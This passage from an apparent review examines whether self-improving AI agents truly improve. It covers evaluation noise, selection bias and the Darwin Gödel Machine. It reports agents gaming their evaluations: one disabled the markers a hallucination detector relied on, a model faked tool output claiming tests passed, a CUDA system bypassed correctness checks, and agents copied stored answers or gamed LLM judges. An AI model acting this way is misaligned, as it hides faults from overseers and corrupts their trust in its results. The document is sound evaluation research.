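The agents practiced on easier versions of the games and predicted a score for each of their moves. The software calculated the true scores but hid them from the agents. After every three practice games, the agents played three games of a version that was usually harder, and the researchers didn't add those games to the agents' experience. Each agent's result before any practice was its baseline.

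Over 116,117 moves, the agents' judgement of whether their own move had earned anything matched the true score 88% of the time in Plants vs. Zombies but only 50% of the time in a game about tracking chess pieces. Agents that judged their moves more accurately did not improve noticeably more at the next test (the correlation was −0.010). Each test had only three games, so noise in the scores could have hidden a weak relationship, but a strong one would probably have shown up.

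An agent can know which moves went well and still not know what to do in a new situation. After practising Plants vs. Zombies, GPT-5.5 wrote itself sensible advice about building defences early and covering threatened lanes. Its score then fell from 38.67 to 32.33, because the advice was too general to help it respond to where the zombies were at a given moment. In that game, in Minesweeper and in Snake, agents on average did better with the raw history of their games than with their own summaries. Summaries worked better in games such as Tetris, where a short rule about keeping the surface low and free of holes applies to almost every position.

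Retraining a model on its own practice games produced even more uneven results. Qwen3-8B, a small model, rose from 0 to as high as 30 in a game about trust. In Plants vs. Zombies, it scored 23 before retraining and 6 in all 19 tests afterwards. Its score stayed at zero in three other games. A developer who tested only the trust game would have had good evidence of self-improvement and missed the large decline in Plants vs. Zombies.

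### What a stateless baseline misses

An overall gain can hide a loss on one type of question. Suppose a company tests its agent on 80 questions about online orders and 20 about wholesale invoices. Without its notes, the agent gets 70% of each type right. With them, it gets 90% of the online questions right but only 20% of the wholesale ones. Its total rises from 70 correct answers to 76, even though it has become nearly useless to the wholesale team. The company would see this only if it scored the two groups of questions separately.

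Forgetting can also go unnoticed if the test sequence never returns to earlier material. Asawa and colleagues address part of this problem by splitting each gain into the part from the first problem after each change and the part from the problems that follow. On that first problem, such as the first hand against a new opponent, the agent has only older experience to draw on. GPT-5.4 with its full history and GPT-5.4 with ACE both showed almost no gain on these first problems. They adapted within each stage but carried little over to the next. Giving the agent its early tasks again at the end would test forgetting more directly.

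Improving on familiar kinds of task doesn't show that an agent's learning transfers to new ones. In the grid-puzzle experiments by Lenton and colleagues, saved programs helped far more with returning puzzles than with new kinds. To measure transfer, researchers must use tasks the agent never practised and stop it from learning during the test. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) recommends measuring retention, adaptation to change and transfer separately for this reason.

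A gain also doesn't show which part of the learned state produced it. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) compares agents that work through 100 tasks in sequence with agents that start each task afresh. The difference combines the effects of the retained conversation, feedback and saved skills, so the paper adds a version that keeps the conversation but not the skills. *PAST-Bench* (2026) switches retained experience on and off in otherwise matched runs, then checks the traces for signs that the agent used it.

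When the gain is zero, *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* suggests four checks, in order: whether the memory still holds the information, whether the information reached the agent, whether the agent used it, and whether using it changed the result. The puzzle-solving agent that stored every rule but usually received the wrong ones would fail the second check.

If an agent learns by changing its weights, the developer has to keep the old weights and run them in the same scaffold on the same tasks as a baseline. Deleting the agent's notes isn't enough, because the changes remain in the weights. Cursor can make this comparison for Composer if it stores earlier versions, but a customer who has access only to the current version can't.

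## How much apparent improvement is measurement noise?

Suppose the company asks its agent the same hundred questions with and without its notes, and the agent gets 66 right with them and 61 without. Before crediting the notes with the five-point gain, the company could run the test twice without notes. If those two scores also come out as 61 and 66, the score can rise by five points without any change to the agent.

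A test's measured null is the amount of apparent change it reports when the system has not changed. Researchers find it by putting an unchanged system through exactly the same test as the one that may have improved. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Phantom Gains* for a language model that trained on its own answers, and found seven ways in which the usual measurements could have led them to a false conclusion.

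### A model that never trained

The model was Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, and the subject was mathematics. In each of three rounds, the model attempted 256 problems, a filter kept some of the answers, and training adjusted the model's weights to make answers like those more likely. Xu and colleagues tested three forms of self-training:

- STaR keeps the model's answers that match the answer key.
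- Majority-vote training needs no key. The model attempts each problem eight times, and the filter keeps answers that agree with the most common result.
- A reinforcement learning version uses the same vote as a reward, so it also makes the losing answers less likely.

For comparison, they trained another copy on correct answers written by a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, a method known as distillation. They kept a further copy frozen, with no training, and ran it on all the same tests as the others.

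Because an average score can hide losses, the researchers kept a tally for each problem. Their main summary of it is the corruption-to-learning ratio:

$$\text{CLR} = \frac{\text{problems solved before training but not after}}{\text{problems solved after training but not before}}$$

Above 1, the model has lost more problems than it has gained.

The simplest way to count gains and losses is to compare one answer per problem before training with one after. On 200 problems at temperature zero, the frozen model appeared to lose nine problems and gain six, or 1.5 losses per gain. If the model had been trained, this result would have looked like evidence that training destroys more than it adds.

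The main cause of this noise was batching requests, which can change a model's output even at temperature zero. On one geometry problem, the frozen model's two responses were identical for the first 1,523 characters, then diverged and gave final answers of 180 and 120. When the researchers sent 64 requests at a time, 16 of the 200 verdicts (8%) changed between two passes. When they sent requests one at a time, four (2%) still changed.

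They therefore drew 128 answers per problem and measured the solve rate, the share that were correct. To keep small fluctuations from counting as changes, a problem normally had to reach a solve rate of about 59% to count as gained and fall below about 41% to count as lost. By this measure, the frozen model lost one of the same 200 problems and gained none. One of the nine it had appeared to lose earlier had a solve rate of 89.8% both times.

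### New abilities and lucky answers

Training might teach a model to solve problems that were out of its reach, or it might only make the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. Researchers try to separate the two with the expansion rate, which considers only problems the untrained model never solved in its 128 attempts:

$$\text{ER}_m = \frac{\text{never solved before, solved at least } m \text{ times after}}{\text{never solved before}}$$

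Earlier work used $m = 1$, so one correct attempt was enough to count a problem as solved. At that threshold, on 60 problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest, the frozen model had an expansion rate of 28%, because it solved 7 of the 25 problems it hadn't solved before. One of the 7 asks for a probability, and the model nearly always divides by 32,767 instead of 32,768. It used the right number in one attempt out of 128. The distilled model solved the same problem in 49 attempts out of 128, but the expansion rate counts each result as one new ability.

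Requiring two correct answers ($m = 2$) brings the frozen model's rate down to zero, because all seven of its expansions were single correct answers. A larger check by Xu and colleagues shows that this zero understates the noise. They had eleven independent evaluations of the same untrained model on AIME, because they tested it before applying each training method. Pairing each evaluation with every other, in both orders, gives 110 before-and-after comparisons with no change to the model. Across those pairs, the rate at $m = 2$ was 5.8% on average and 13.6% in the worst case. Majority-vote training scored 4.8%, which is below that average but would have counted as a small real effect against a null of zero.

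A higher threshold doesn't fix this because, on many of the problems with no correct answers before training, the model failed only by chance. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will get no correct answers in 28% of batches of 128 attempts, and at least two in 37%. The null doesn't come close to zero until $m = 5$, where the measure also misses a third of the distilled model's expansions.

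Trusting a null measured only once is therefore a mistake in itself, and a few more measurements may not be enough. With four evaluations of the untrained model, the estimated null at $m = 2$ could have been anywhere from 2.2% to 9.8%, depending on which four the researchers had. They needed nine evaluations to get the estimate to within two percentage points.

Their replacement has no threshold. They pool the eleven evaluations into 1,408 attempts per problem and test each problem separately against the trained model's 128. Say the untrained model never solved a problem and the trained model solved it twice. If training had changed nothing, the two correct answers could have fallen anywhere among the 1,536 attempts, and the chance that both fell among the last 128 is

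$$\frac{128}{1536} \times \frac{127}{1535} \approx 0.7\%.$$

This is Fisher's exact test. Some of the 60 problems would pass it by luck, so a further correction limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5%. To measure how often the new test detects improvement when there is none, the researchers treated each evaluation of the untrained model in turn as the "after". The test detected no improvements in any of the eleven evaluations.

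### Length limits, small samples and luck in training

The distilled model copied its teacher's wordy style, and the share of its answers that hit the length limit rose from 16.5% to 65.3% after one round. Answers cut off before their conclusion counted as wrong, so distillation appeared to be the most destructive method. Among answers that finished, the model's accuracy had risen from 65.6% to 84.5%. Recording how many answers are cut off is easy and reveals the problem.

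A test with too few problems can hide a real difference. Only problems that a model is close to solving or close to failing are likely to switch between solved and unsolved, so counting changes takes far more data than measuring an average score. The researchers estimated that they would need about 249 changes per method to tell STaR from majority-vote training. A pilot with 112 problems gave them 24, and someone who stopped there might have concluded that the methods didn't differ. For the main comparison, they assembled 1,163 problems that the untrained model solved about half the time.

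Repeating the training with a different random seed can turn a net gain into a net loss. The seed is the number that fixes chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples. In the first run, majority-vote training lost 0.55 problems for each one it gained. In two more runs that differed only in the seed, it lost 1.53 and 1.33. STaR varied less, with ratios between 0.45 and 0.74.

The last failure was a false alarm about safety. On ten harmful requests, self-training appeared to lower the model's refusal rate by ten percentage points, but the drop disappeared with 50 requests. The larger test also gave inconsistent results. Three runs on the same stored models estimated the effect of majority-vote training at −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 points, and only the −11.5 estimate was statistically significant. Xu and colleagues conclude only that any change was smaller than about 11 points.

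### What training did change

Some findings remained after all these controls. The untrained model solved 22 of the 60 AIME problems at most five times in 1,408 attempts. Distillation clearly improved the solve rate on 8 to 11 of these problems in each of three runs, while none of the three forms of self-training did so on more than two. Distillation also raised overall accuracy by 13 to 16 points, far more than self-training did, but in a statistical model its gains on rarely solved problems were even larger than this general improvement would predict.

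The evidence is weaker for the ten of the 22 problems that the untrained model never solved. Across all the runs, distillation improved five of them and self-training improved two, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

STaR and majority-vote training also made the model worse at some problems. On the 1,163 medium-difficulty problems, STaR lost 106 and majority-vote training lost 88, compared with a typical 8 for the frozen model. More than half of these losses were larger than any change in solve rate that the frozen model showed. Yet STaR's average accuracy rose by 5.6 points in the same run. On a problem about writing 199 in binary, majority-vote training cut the solve rate from 104 in 128 to 8 in 128. The trained model still converted the number correctly, but then counted six ones in 11000111, which has five.

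The reinforcement learning version collapsed on the AIME runs, with the model repeating itself until it hit the length limit. In one of the three runs, the majority vote's accuracy rose from 77.9% to 85.1% in the last round before the collapse, so a developer who watched only that measure would have thought training was going well.

These results come from one small model, on mathematics, after roughly 270 training steps. The 1,163 problems were chosen because they could easily change state, so the number of losses is weak evidence of how much a model would forget in ordinary use. A longer training run, or a method that invents its own harder problems, might also do better.

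### Agents that learn in text

An agent that learns by writing notes also needs a measured null, because its answers vary even when its notes stay the same. Measuring the null requires freezing the agent, so the company would have to restore the same notes file before every question. The advice to repeat the learning process and watch for length limits also applies. The test on each problem is harder to apply, because a maths problem is easy to attempt a hundred times, but an agent's task may take hours and alter the systems it works on. An experiment on weights can't show whether notes give an agent new abilities or destroy old ones.

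Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much the scores of unchanged coding agents vary between runs. They ran 12 combinations of model, scaffold and temperature ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. Each agent's best and worst scores were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart, and setting the temperature to zero didn't help. In one pair of runs, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, then one run continued with "Let me search" and eventually failed, while the other continued with "Let me check" and succeeded.

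Scores vary more when there are fewer tasks. *Trace Evolution Bench* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a frozen agent built on DeepSeek v4 Pro four times on the same 40 coding tasks. In one series it scored 62.5%, 62.5%, 65.0% and 52.5%. On 40 office tasks, the unchanged agent's scores differed by as much as 17.5 points.

They then let agents learn from their own traces by revising an instruction, building a playbook or collecting insights. A learning run passed only if the agent's gain exceeded the frozen agent's by more than the full range of the frozen agent's scores. With DeepSeek on the coding tasks, seven of nine learning runs passed. Only two runs passed with a GLM model and one with a MiniMax model. No DeepSeek run passed on the office tasks or on a set of manufacturing questions.

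The seven successes are weaker evidence than they seem. The frozen DeepSeek agent's score fell in all three series, by up to 10 points, and subtracting that fall makes the learning agent's gain look larger. Without the subtraction, only three of the seven gains exceeded the range. The subtraction is right if something made both agents worse over time, such as a change at the model's provider, but it adds noise if the frozen agent's score fell by chance. Every failure on the coding tasks came from running out of the 12 permitted steps, so a note that only helped the agent finish in fewer steps could also raise its score.

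Researchers sometimes try to cancel noise by giving both versions of an agent the same random seeds. This failed for the customer service agents in *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* (2026), which talk to a simulated customer. The customer's first message differed in 59% of the pairs of runs that shared a seed, and the results on a given task were no more alike than expected by chance.

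The same paper measures how much luck alone can make a repair look successful. Tasks selected for their failures succeeded 46.4% of the time when first collected and 50.8% when rerun without a repair. Tasks that had always succeeded fell to 92.9% when rerun. Comparing each updated agent with those old results, instead of with a new run of the old agent, would have reversed 22 of the 60 decisions to keep or undo a change.

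### Choosing the best of many versions

Many self-improving systems generate several versions of a prompt, a skill or their own code and keep the one that scores best. One example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own program. Choosing the highest score favours versions that were lucky on the test.

Suppose the company tries 80 new versions of its agent's instructions. All are equally good and answer 40% of questions correctly, and the company scores each one on 60 independent questions. The standard deviation of such a score is

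$$\sqrt{\frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{60}} \approx 0.063.$$

The highest of 80 values drawn from a normal distribution lies on average about 2.43 standard deviations above the mean, so the company should expect a best score of about

$$0.40 + 2.43 \times 0.063 \approx 0.55.$$

It would seem to have found a version that is 15 points better, although no version is better than any other.

The effect is smaller when every version faces the same questions and the questions vary in difficulty. Suppose every version always gets the same 18 of the 60 right, always gets the same 30 wrong, and has an even chance on each of the remaining 12. The average is still 40%, but luck can affect only those 12 questions, so the expected best score falls to about 47%.

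Real versions do differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually genuine. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the rest. If the versions' true success rates have a standard deviation of $s$, and the noise in each score has a standard deviation of $e$, the winner's score overstates its true quality by an average of

$$\frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2 + e^2}}\,\kappa_K,$$

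where $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal draws, or 2.43 for 80 versions. With $s = 0$ this gives the 15 points above. If true quality varied as much as the noise, the winner would really be about 11 points better than average, and its score would make it look 22 points better.

The formula assumes new test questions each time, but most systems reuse the same ones. Hu and Tang had Qwen models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as sorting bank customers' queries, and kept the best of four rewrites if it beat the current version. When they used 16 items to choose between versions, the final score on those items was 13 to 20 points higher than on 600 separate items. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

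A reported gain can be large even when there is no real gain. When Qwen3.5-4B started from a competent instruction and used 16 items, the reported gains on two tasks were 12.5 and 14.1 points, but the real changes were −2.2 and 0.0. Stricter rules for accepting a rewritten instruction didn't reliably produce better final instructions, because they also rejected real improvements.

Testing on fresh tasks corrects the reported gain. If the company gives its winning version 60 new questions, it should expect a score of 40%, though any single result could easily be six points off. Hu and Tang scored the first and last versions on 64 items that had not been used in the selection. This removed the average bias and reduced the typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points, using about a tenth of the resources the search required. The items are no longer fresh once anyone uses them to choose a version.

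Testing an agent on separate tasks can also show that it has adapted to its practice material. In *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026), the Meta-Harness method raised an agent's score from 51.1% to 57.8% on the tasks used for improvement, but the score on other tasks from the same field stayed at 38.0%. Several competing methods did raise scores on those other tasks.

### How many tasks and repetitions a comparison needs

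When two versions answer the same questions, only the questions that just one of them gets right show which is better. If the new version fixes five answers and spoils none, it may still be no better than the old one, because two equally good versions would produce a split at least this one-sided 6.25% of the time. With six answers fixed and none spoiled, that chance falls to about 3%, which is below the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

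On 60 tasks, solving six more is a ten-point gain. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) calculates that a comparison of this size would detect a true five-point gain only about 8% of the time. Even a good method can be unable to pass if the model starts with a high score. In the paper's own experiment, the model got 56 of 60 arithmetic problems right from the start, so a perfect correction method could have fixed only four.

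For a rough sample size, let $d$ be the gain to be detected and $p$ the share of questions on which the two versions disagree. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) uses a standard approximation which, rearranged for an 80% chance of detecting the gain, gives

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,p}{d^2}.$$

If the new version fixes some answers and spoils none, then $p = d = 0.05$ and the company needs about 157 questions. If it fixes 12.5% of the answers and spoils 7.5%, the gain is still five points, but $p$ is 0.20 and the company needs about 630. If each version were tested on different questions, the company would need around 1,500 per version. A few hundred shared questions is therefore a reasonable minimum for detecting a five-point gain, and the hundred questions at the start of this section were too few.

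Asking each question several times reduces the disagreements that come from chance. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that, for agents whose scores varied by a typical amount on the study's 500 tasks, detecting a five-point gain takes two runs of the whole benchmark per agent, detecting a two-point gain takes nine, and detecting a one-point gain takes 36. These figures apply to differences on those tasks, and more runs wouldn't show whether a gain extends to others. A company also can't safely use the estimates for its own agent because, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out, the variation depends on the model, the tasks and the test setup together.

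Even 600 questions would test only one notes file. If the agent started again and met the same employees in a different order, it might write better or worse notes. To find out whether note-taking helps in general, the company would have to let the agent build its notes from scratch several times and test each version. When Jia and Li did this with their driving agent, the promising first result was the exception among ten. Retraining a model can matter just as much. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), changing only the training seed moved the score about twice as much as the usual margin of error for a 1,000-item test would suggest.

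Even when a study repeats the training many times, it still needs to repeat the test. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) examined 30 training runs of a small neural network with a built-in memory, which learned tasks in a grid world. Only 16% of the variation between the runs' final scores was test noise, so most of it reflected real differences in what the networks had learned. But whether a run counted as having "acquired" the task depended on a cutoff, and retesting the same saved networks changed the result for 8 of the 30.

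## Can an agent raise its score without getting better?

If a version of an agent scored well by luck, its score usually drops when someone retests it on new questions. A version that exploits a flaw in the test can keep its high score as long as the flaw remains, so retesting it the same way doesn't expose the flaw.

An ideal self-improving machine wouldn't rely on test scores at all. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program that combines an ordinary method for solving problems with a routine that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its own code, what its designers know about the environment, and which events count as reward. The machine changes its code only after proving that

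$$\mathbb{E}[\text{future reward} \mid \text{rewrite now}] > \mathbb{E}[\text{future reward} \mid \text{keep the current code}].$$

If the machine keeps its current code, it also keeps searching, so the right-hand side includes the value of any better rewrite it might find later. A rewrite that helps a little now but would block a much better one fails the test.

Even this machine would miss some improvements. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic contains true statements that it can't prove, and some of those could be about useful rewrites. Proofs about other useful rewrites would take too long to find.

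Nobody can write such proofs for an agent built on a language model, because they would need axioms that predict what employees will ask and how a model with billions of weights will respond to a new tool. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a test-running tool designed for a different setup, which may confuse a coding agent even though it sounds certain to help.

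A proof would also cover only the reward as written. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, total reward rises by 3 whenever a particular input is "11". If the machine could prove that a rewrite would produce more of those inputs, the rewrite would qualify even if it did nothing useful.

### Replacing proofs with test scores

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) tests its code rewrites instead of proving that they help. It starts with one simple coding agent, which has a command line and an editor that can only view or overwrite whole files. The system changes the agent's Python code but leaves the language model's weights fixed.

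The DGM keeps an archive of every version that can still edit code, including versions that score worse than the one they came from. In each round, it picks a parent from the archive. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement. The parent writes that improvement into its own code, and the DGM runs the resulting child on the tests.

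The chance of picking a parent is proportional to

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\alpha - 0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1 + n},$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of tasks it solved and $n$ is the number of working children it already has. A version that solves half its tasks has a weight of 0.5 before it has children and 0.1 after four. An untried version that solves 20% has a weight of about 0.05, so the DGM will still sometimes build on it.

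The DGM tests weak versions on fewer tasks to save money. Each new version first attempts 10 tasks, which show whether it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. On SWE-bench Verified, a version attempts another 140 tasks if it solves over 40% of the first 60 and ranks in the archive's top two. A full DGM run on this benchmark takes about two weeks and costs around $22,000.

After 80 rounds, the best version solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the initial agent. It could view selected lines of a file, replace an exact piece of text, and make several attempts at a task, with another model choosing the best. Scores depended heavily on the details of a change. Two versions were both meant to add finer editing, but one scored 23.3% and the other 40.5%.

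The researchers ran the DGM separately on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. Its score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used to compare versions, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The gain was almost a third smaller on the full benchmark, as one would expect after choosing the best of many noisy scores. The full benchmark includes the original 50 tasks, so the gain on the others was probably a little smaller still.

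### What the controls rule out

Zhang and colleagues compared the DGM with three restricted versions of it.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The initial agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always edits the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Always edits the best version so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |

The second row shows a test of whether agents get better at improving themselves. When the initial agent made all the edits, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 for the full DGM, so most of the improvement didn't depend on better agents doing the editing. The other 11 points may come from self-editing, but the full DGM also cost more than twice as much to run and had more candidates to choose from, because 51.3% of its children could still edit code, compared with 32.5% in the other version.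 A stricter control would have given both versions the same budget.

The last two rows suggest that the archive helps. Without it, one bad edit can spoil every later version, and always returning to the best version did worse than spreading the search. Zhang and colleagues repeated the full DGM three times on Polyglot and averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The high score was therefore not a single lucky run, but repeating the run doesn't remove the bias from picking winners, because the winner is still selected within each run.

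The study lacks a control in which the initial agent gets more attempts at each task. The best version makes several attempts, and the researchers acknowledge that higher-scoring agents cost more to run. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) cites later work that found that automatically rewriting a scaffold may not beat using more computation on each answer.

None of these comparisons can reveal a flaw in the tests, because every version took the same tests. The transfer experiments are more informative about such flaws.

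| Where the agent evolved | What the researchers changed | Initial agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Model: Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | Model: o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Benchmark: Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | Benchmark: SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot | Model: Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Model: Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

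The third row is the best evidence that the DGM produced a better coding agent. That agent evolved without Polyglot, yet it did almost as well there as the one that evolved on it. This matters because the model that proposed improvements could read SWE-bench's private tests, so it could in principle have put answers into the agent's code. The researchers inspected the changes by hand and found no sign of this, and answers to SWE-bench would not have helped on Polyglot.

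Changing only the model is a weaker test, since a trick that works on particular tasks might work with any model. In the last two rows, the agent that evolved on Polyglot with o3-mini also gained only about one point with either Claude model, which gives little support to the researchers' conclusion that the improvements carry over between models.

### An agent that disabled the detector

Zhang and colleagues also used the DGM to try to fix a fault in its own agents. When its context got very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without calling the tool. In one case it described six passing tests that had never run. Sakana AI explains in *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, its own account of the project, that these fake logs then became part of the agent's context, so it later treated its code as tested.

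To detect imitated tool calls, the researchers had the scaffold add special markers to the log whenever the agent actually used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. On each of three tasks, an agent could earn one point for avoiding imitation and a second for using tools in every call to the model. The researchers hid the checking code from the agents and told them not to change the markers.

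Over 150 rounds, one version reached an average of 1.67 by partly fixing the problem, for instance by removing invented tool results from the output. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after two edits without fixing the fault. It had changed the logging so that the markers the checker looked for no longer appeared.

The experiment does not show that the model intended to deceive anyone. A system that keeps the highest-scoring version would favour this edit even if the model had only meant to tidy the logs. A developer who looked only at the scores would have chosen the version that disabled the check over the one that partly fixed the fault.

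The researchers discovered what had happened because the DGM stores every code change together with the version it came from. They could trace the perfect score back to the edit that produced it and read the few lines that had removed the markers. This kind of gaming was more common when agents could see the checking code. Hiding the code reduced the gaming but didn't stop it entirely, because the agents could still alter the log that the checker read.

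### Speed-ups that came from the test

Researchers call it reward hacking when a system raises its score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. Sakana AI's AI CUDA Engineer is a well-documented case. It tries to speed up CUDA kernels, which are small routines that run on Nvidia's graphics chips. A model proposes kernels, a test scores them, and the system builds on the best. An agent that rewrites itself runs the same kind of loop, but on its own code.

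*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) originally reported speed-ups of up to 381 times on particular operations, with a median of 1.34 times across all 250 tasks. Outside programmers then tried to reproduce the speed-ups and couldn't.

*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025) reproduces a correction from Sakana. The company said that a weakness in how the evaluation code handled memory had sometimes let the system skip the correctness check, and that the system had also found other flaws in the benchmark's tasks. Sakana apologised and promised to revise its paper. Before the announcement, it had already caught the system reusing results from an earlier calculation, but finding that exploit hadn't led it to all the others.

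In their revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), Lange, Sun and colleagues ran their method on 200 tasks from KernelBench, the usual benchmark for this work. The average speed-up fell from 3.13 times to 1.49 times when they excluded tasks with exploitable flaws. Some fake kernels had appeared to be 50 to 120 times faster. According to Kang, in *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken*, 31% of the Sakana kernels that the test had graded correct were wrong.

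Searching through many candidates makes rare exploits much more likely to matter. Suppose one candidate in a hundred happens to exploit a flaw and gets the top score. Among 80 independent candidates, the chance that at least one does so is

$$1 - 0.99^{80} \approx 55\%,$$

and the system will then select that candidate and build later ones on it. The largest speed-ups therefore deserve the most suspicion, while a median changes little if a few results are fake.

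### Gaming by current agents

Flaws of this kind are still common in tests for agents. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,968 command-line tasks from five benchmarks and found that leading models could game 323 of them (16%) when given only the task description. This figure measures how many tasks can be gamed, not how often agents game them in ordinary use.

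Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, used a model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to search the published records of five self-improving systems for tampering in each round's code changes. An obvious example would be two lines that overwrite an agent's measured accuracy with 100% before saving it. Luna reported at least one problem in 63.1% of rounds for the DGM and 73.6% for HyperAgents, a later system, but only 18.3% for AFlow.

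Wang and colleagues count seven kinds of breach, including missing components and records that name the wrong source, whether or not the breach raised a score, so these rates don't mean that most of the DGM's progress was fake. Luna also makes mistakes. In tests with planted edits, it found 74.9% of the tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless edits. If a code change contained ten harmless edits and Luna flagged each with that probability independently, it would wrongly flag the change about 48% of the time. The true rate of false alarms is probably lower, since the researchers designed the harmless edits to resemble tampering, but they couldn't check this because they had no verified labels for the real code changes.

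*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) uses hidden tests to measure gaming. Coding agents receive a description of a program and a set of visible tests, each covering one feature. The hidden tests combine those features the way a real user would. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones, and the gap was larger for smaller models. The gap shows that the visible score is too high, but it doesn't fully separate gaming from ordinary incompetence, because an honest programmer can also get each feature right and fail to make them work together.

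Planting weaknesses in a test gives clearer evidence of whether an agent games it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) adds them to 89 coding tasks and automatically detects when an agent games the test by using one. An agent that avoids the planted weaknesses may still exploit others.

### When another model is the judge

Many tasks have no automatic test, so developers use a language model to grade the results. An agent that learns from these grades can also learn the grading model's errors.

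Suppose the company has a second model grade its database agent's answers, and this judge can't query the database. The judge tends to give higher marks to answers that explain a unit conversion, because they sound careful. The company tries several new prompts, one of which tells the agent always to explain its conversions. With that prompt, the agent answers "$31, converted from cents" instead of "$31". Both answers are wrong, but the first gets a higher mark, so the company keeps the prompt and bases its next round of changes on it.

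*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes defect-finding agents whose scores rose without the agents getting better. One change raised an agent's score by making its wording match the phrasing the judge expected, but the agent's precision, the share of its reported defects that were genuine, didn't change. In other runs, agents found saved results from earlier evaluations in their workspace and copied the expected answers. The developers noticed because those agents passed a test case that had accidentally been made impossible to pass honestly.

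Even a fairly accurate judge can let through mostly useless changes if real improvements are rare. Suppose 5 of 100 proposed changes are improvements, and the judge accepts 80% of the improvements and 20% of the rest. It accepts 4 improvements and 19 other changes, so only about 17% of the accepted changes are improvements. Asking the judge several times would reduce its random errors but would not correct a consistent preference for certain phrases, which a search over many prompts is likely to find.

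The damage is smaller if a judge only decides what to test next. In Sakana's revised system, models check each kernel for three types of error, with accuracies of 73% to 82% on small test sets, before the system runs the most promising kernels on a real chip. On the easier type of kernel, this raised the share that worked from 55–70% to 80–85%. A mistaken approval wastes some computing time, but the kernel still has to pass the hardware test.

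### Where results are cheap to check

Defenders of self-improving systems can argue that poor tests cause these failures. If a result is easy to verify, developers can score it with data the agent never sees, then test the highest-scoring agent on something entirely different.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the best recent evidence on this question. It describes AIDE², a system from Weco AI that rewrites the code of a research agent. Each version of the agent had the same budget to work on a set of programming and machine-learning tasks. The agent saw public scores while it worked, but AIDE² used private scores on held-out data to decide which version to keep. In eight days it tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, and the average private score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, which its engineers had developed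 over two years, scored 0.749.

The private scores are not fully independent, because the system used them to choose among 99 rewrites and the agent proposing each rewrite could read the earlier grades. The researchers therefore also ran the final version on four outside benchmarks that were not used in the selection. It matched or beat the production agent on all four, including a weather-forecasting task unlike anything in the selection set. Together with the fixed budget, these results make it hard to attribute the gain to luck, extra computation or flaws in one test.

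AIDE² also reduced reward hacking, though it didn't select for this directly. On a separate set of kernel tasks, the rate fell from 55% to 32%, compared with 39% for the production agent. A developer could reasonably trust that the new version was better at research, but at that rate would still have to check its individual results. The experiment didn't establish that the improved agent was better at improving agents. When one of the new versions proposed the rewrites, the researchers couldn't clearly distinguish its performance from the production agent's.

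Kernels are harder to check than they seem, even though anyone can run one and time it. One run shows only that the kernel gave the right output for one input under one way of measuring time. Some of Sakana's optimised kernels became slower on input sizes that the search hadn't used, while others kept their advantage. *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat* (Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues) describes live competitions in which some entries got past the checker by manipulating the timer, and others got physically impossible scores. Both people and agents competed, and the evaluation code was public.

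Developers can improve such tests by varying the inputs and rejecting speeds the chip can't reach. Zhong and colleagues automate part of this work by having one process attack a test and another repair it. These checks make known tricks harder, but they can't rule out others.

The company could protect its hundred hand-checked questions by keeping the answers where the database agent can't read or change them. But for most questions employees ask, an analyst can check the answer only by working it out again.

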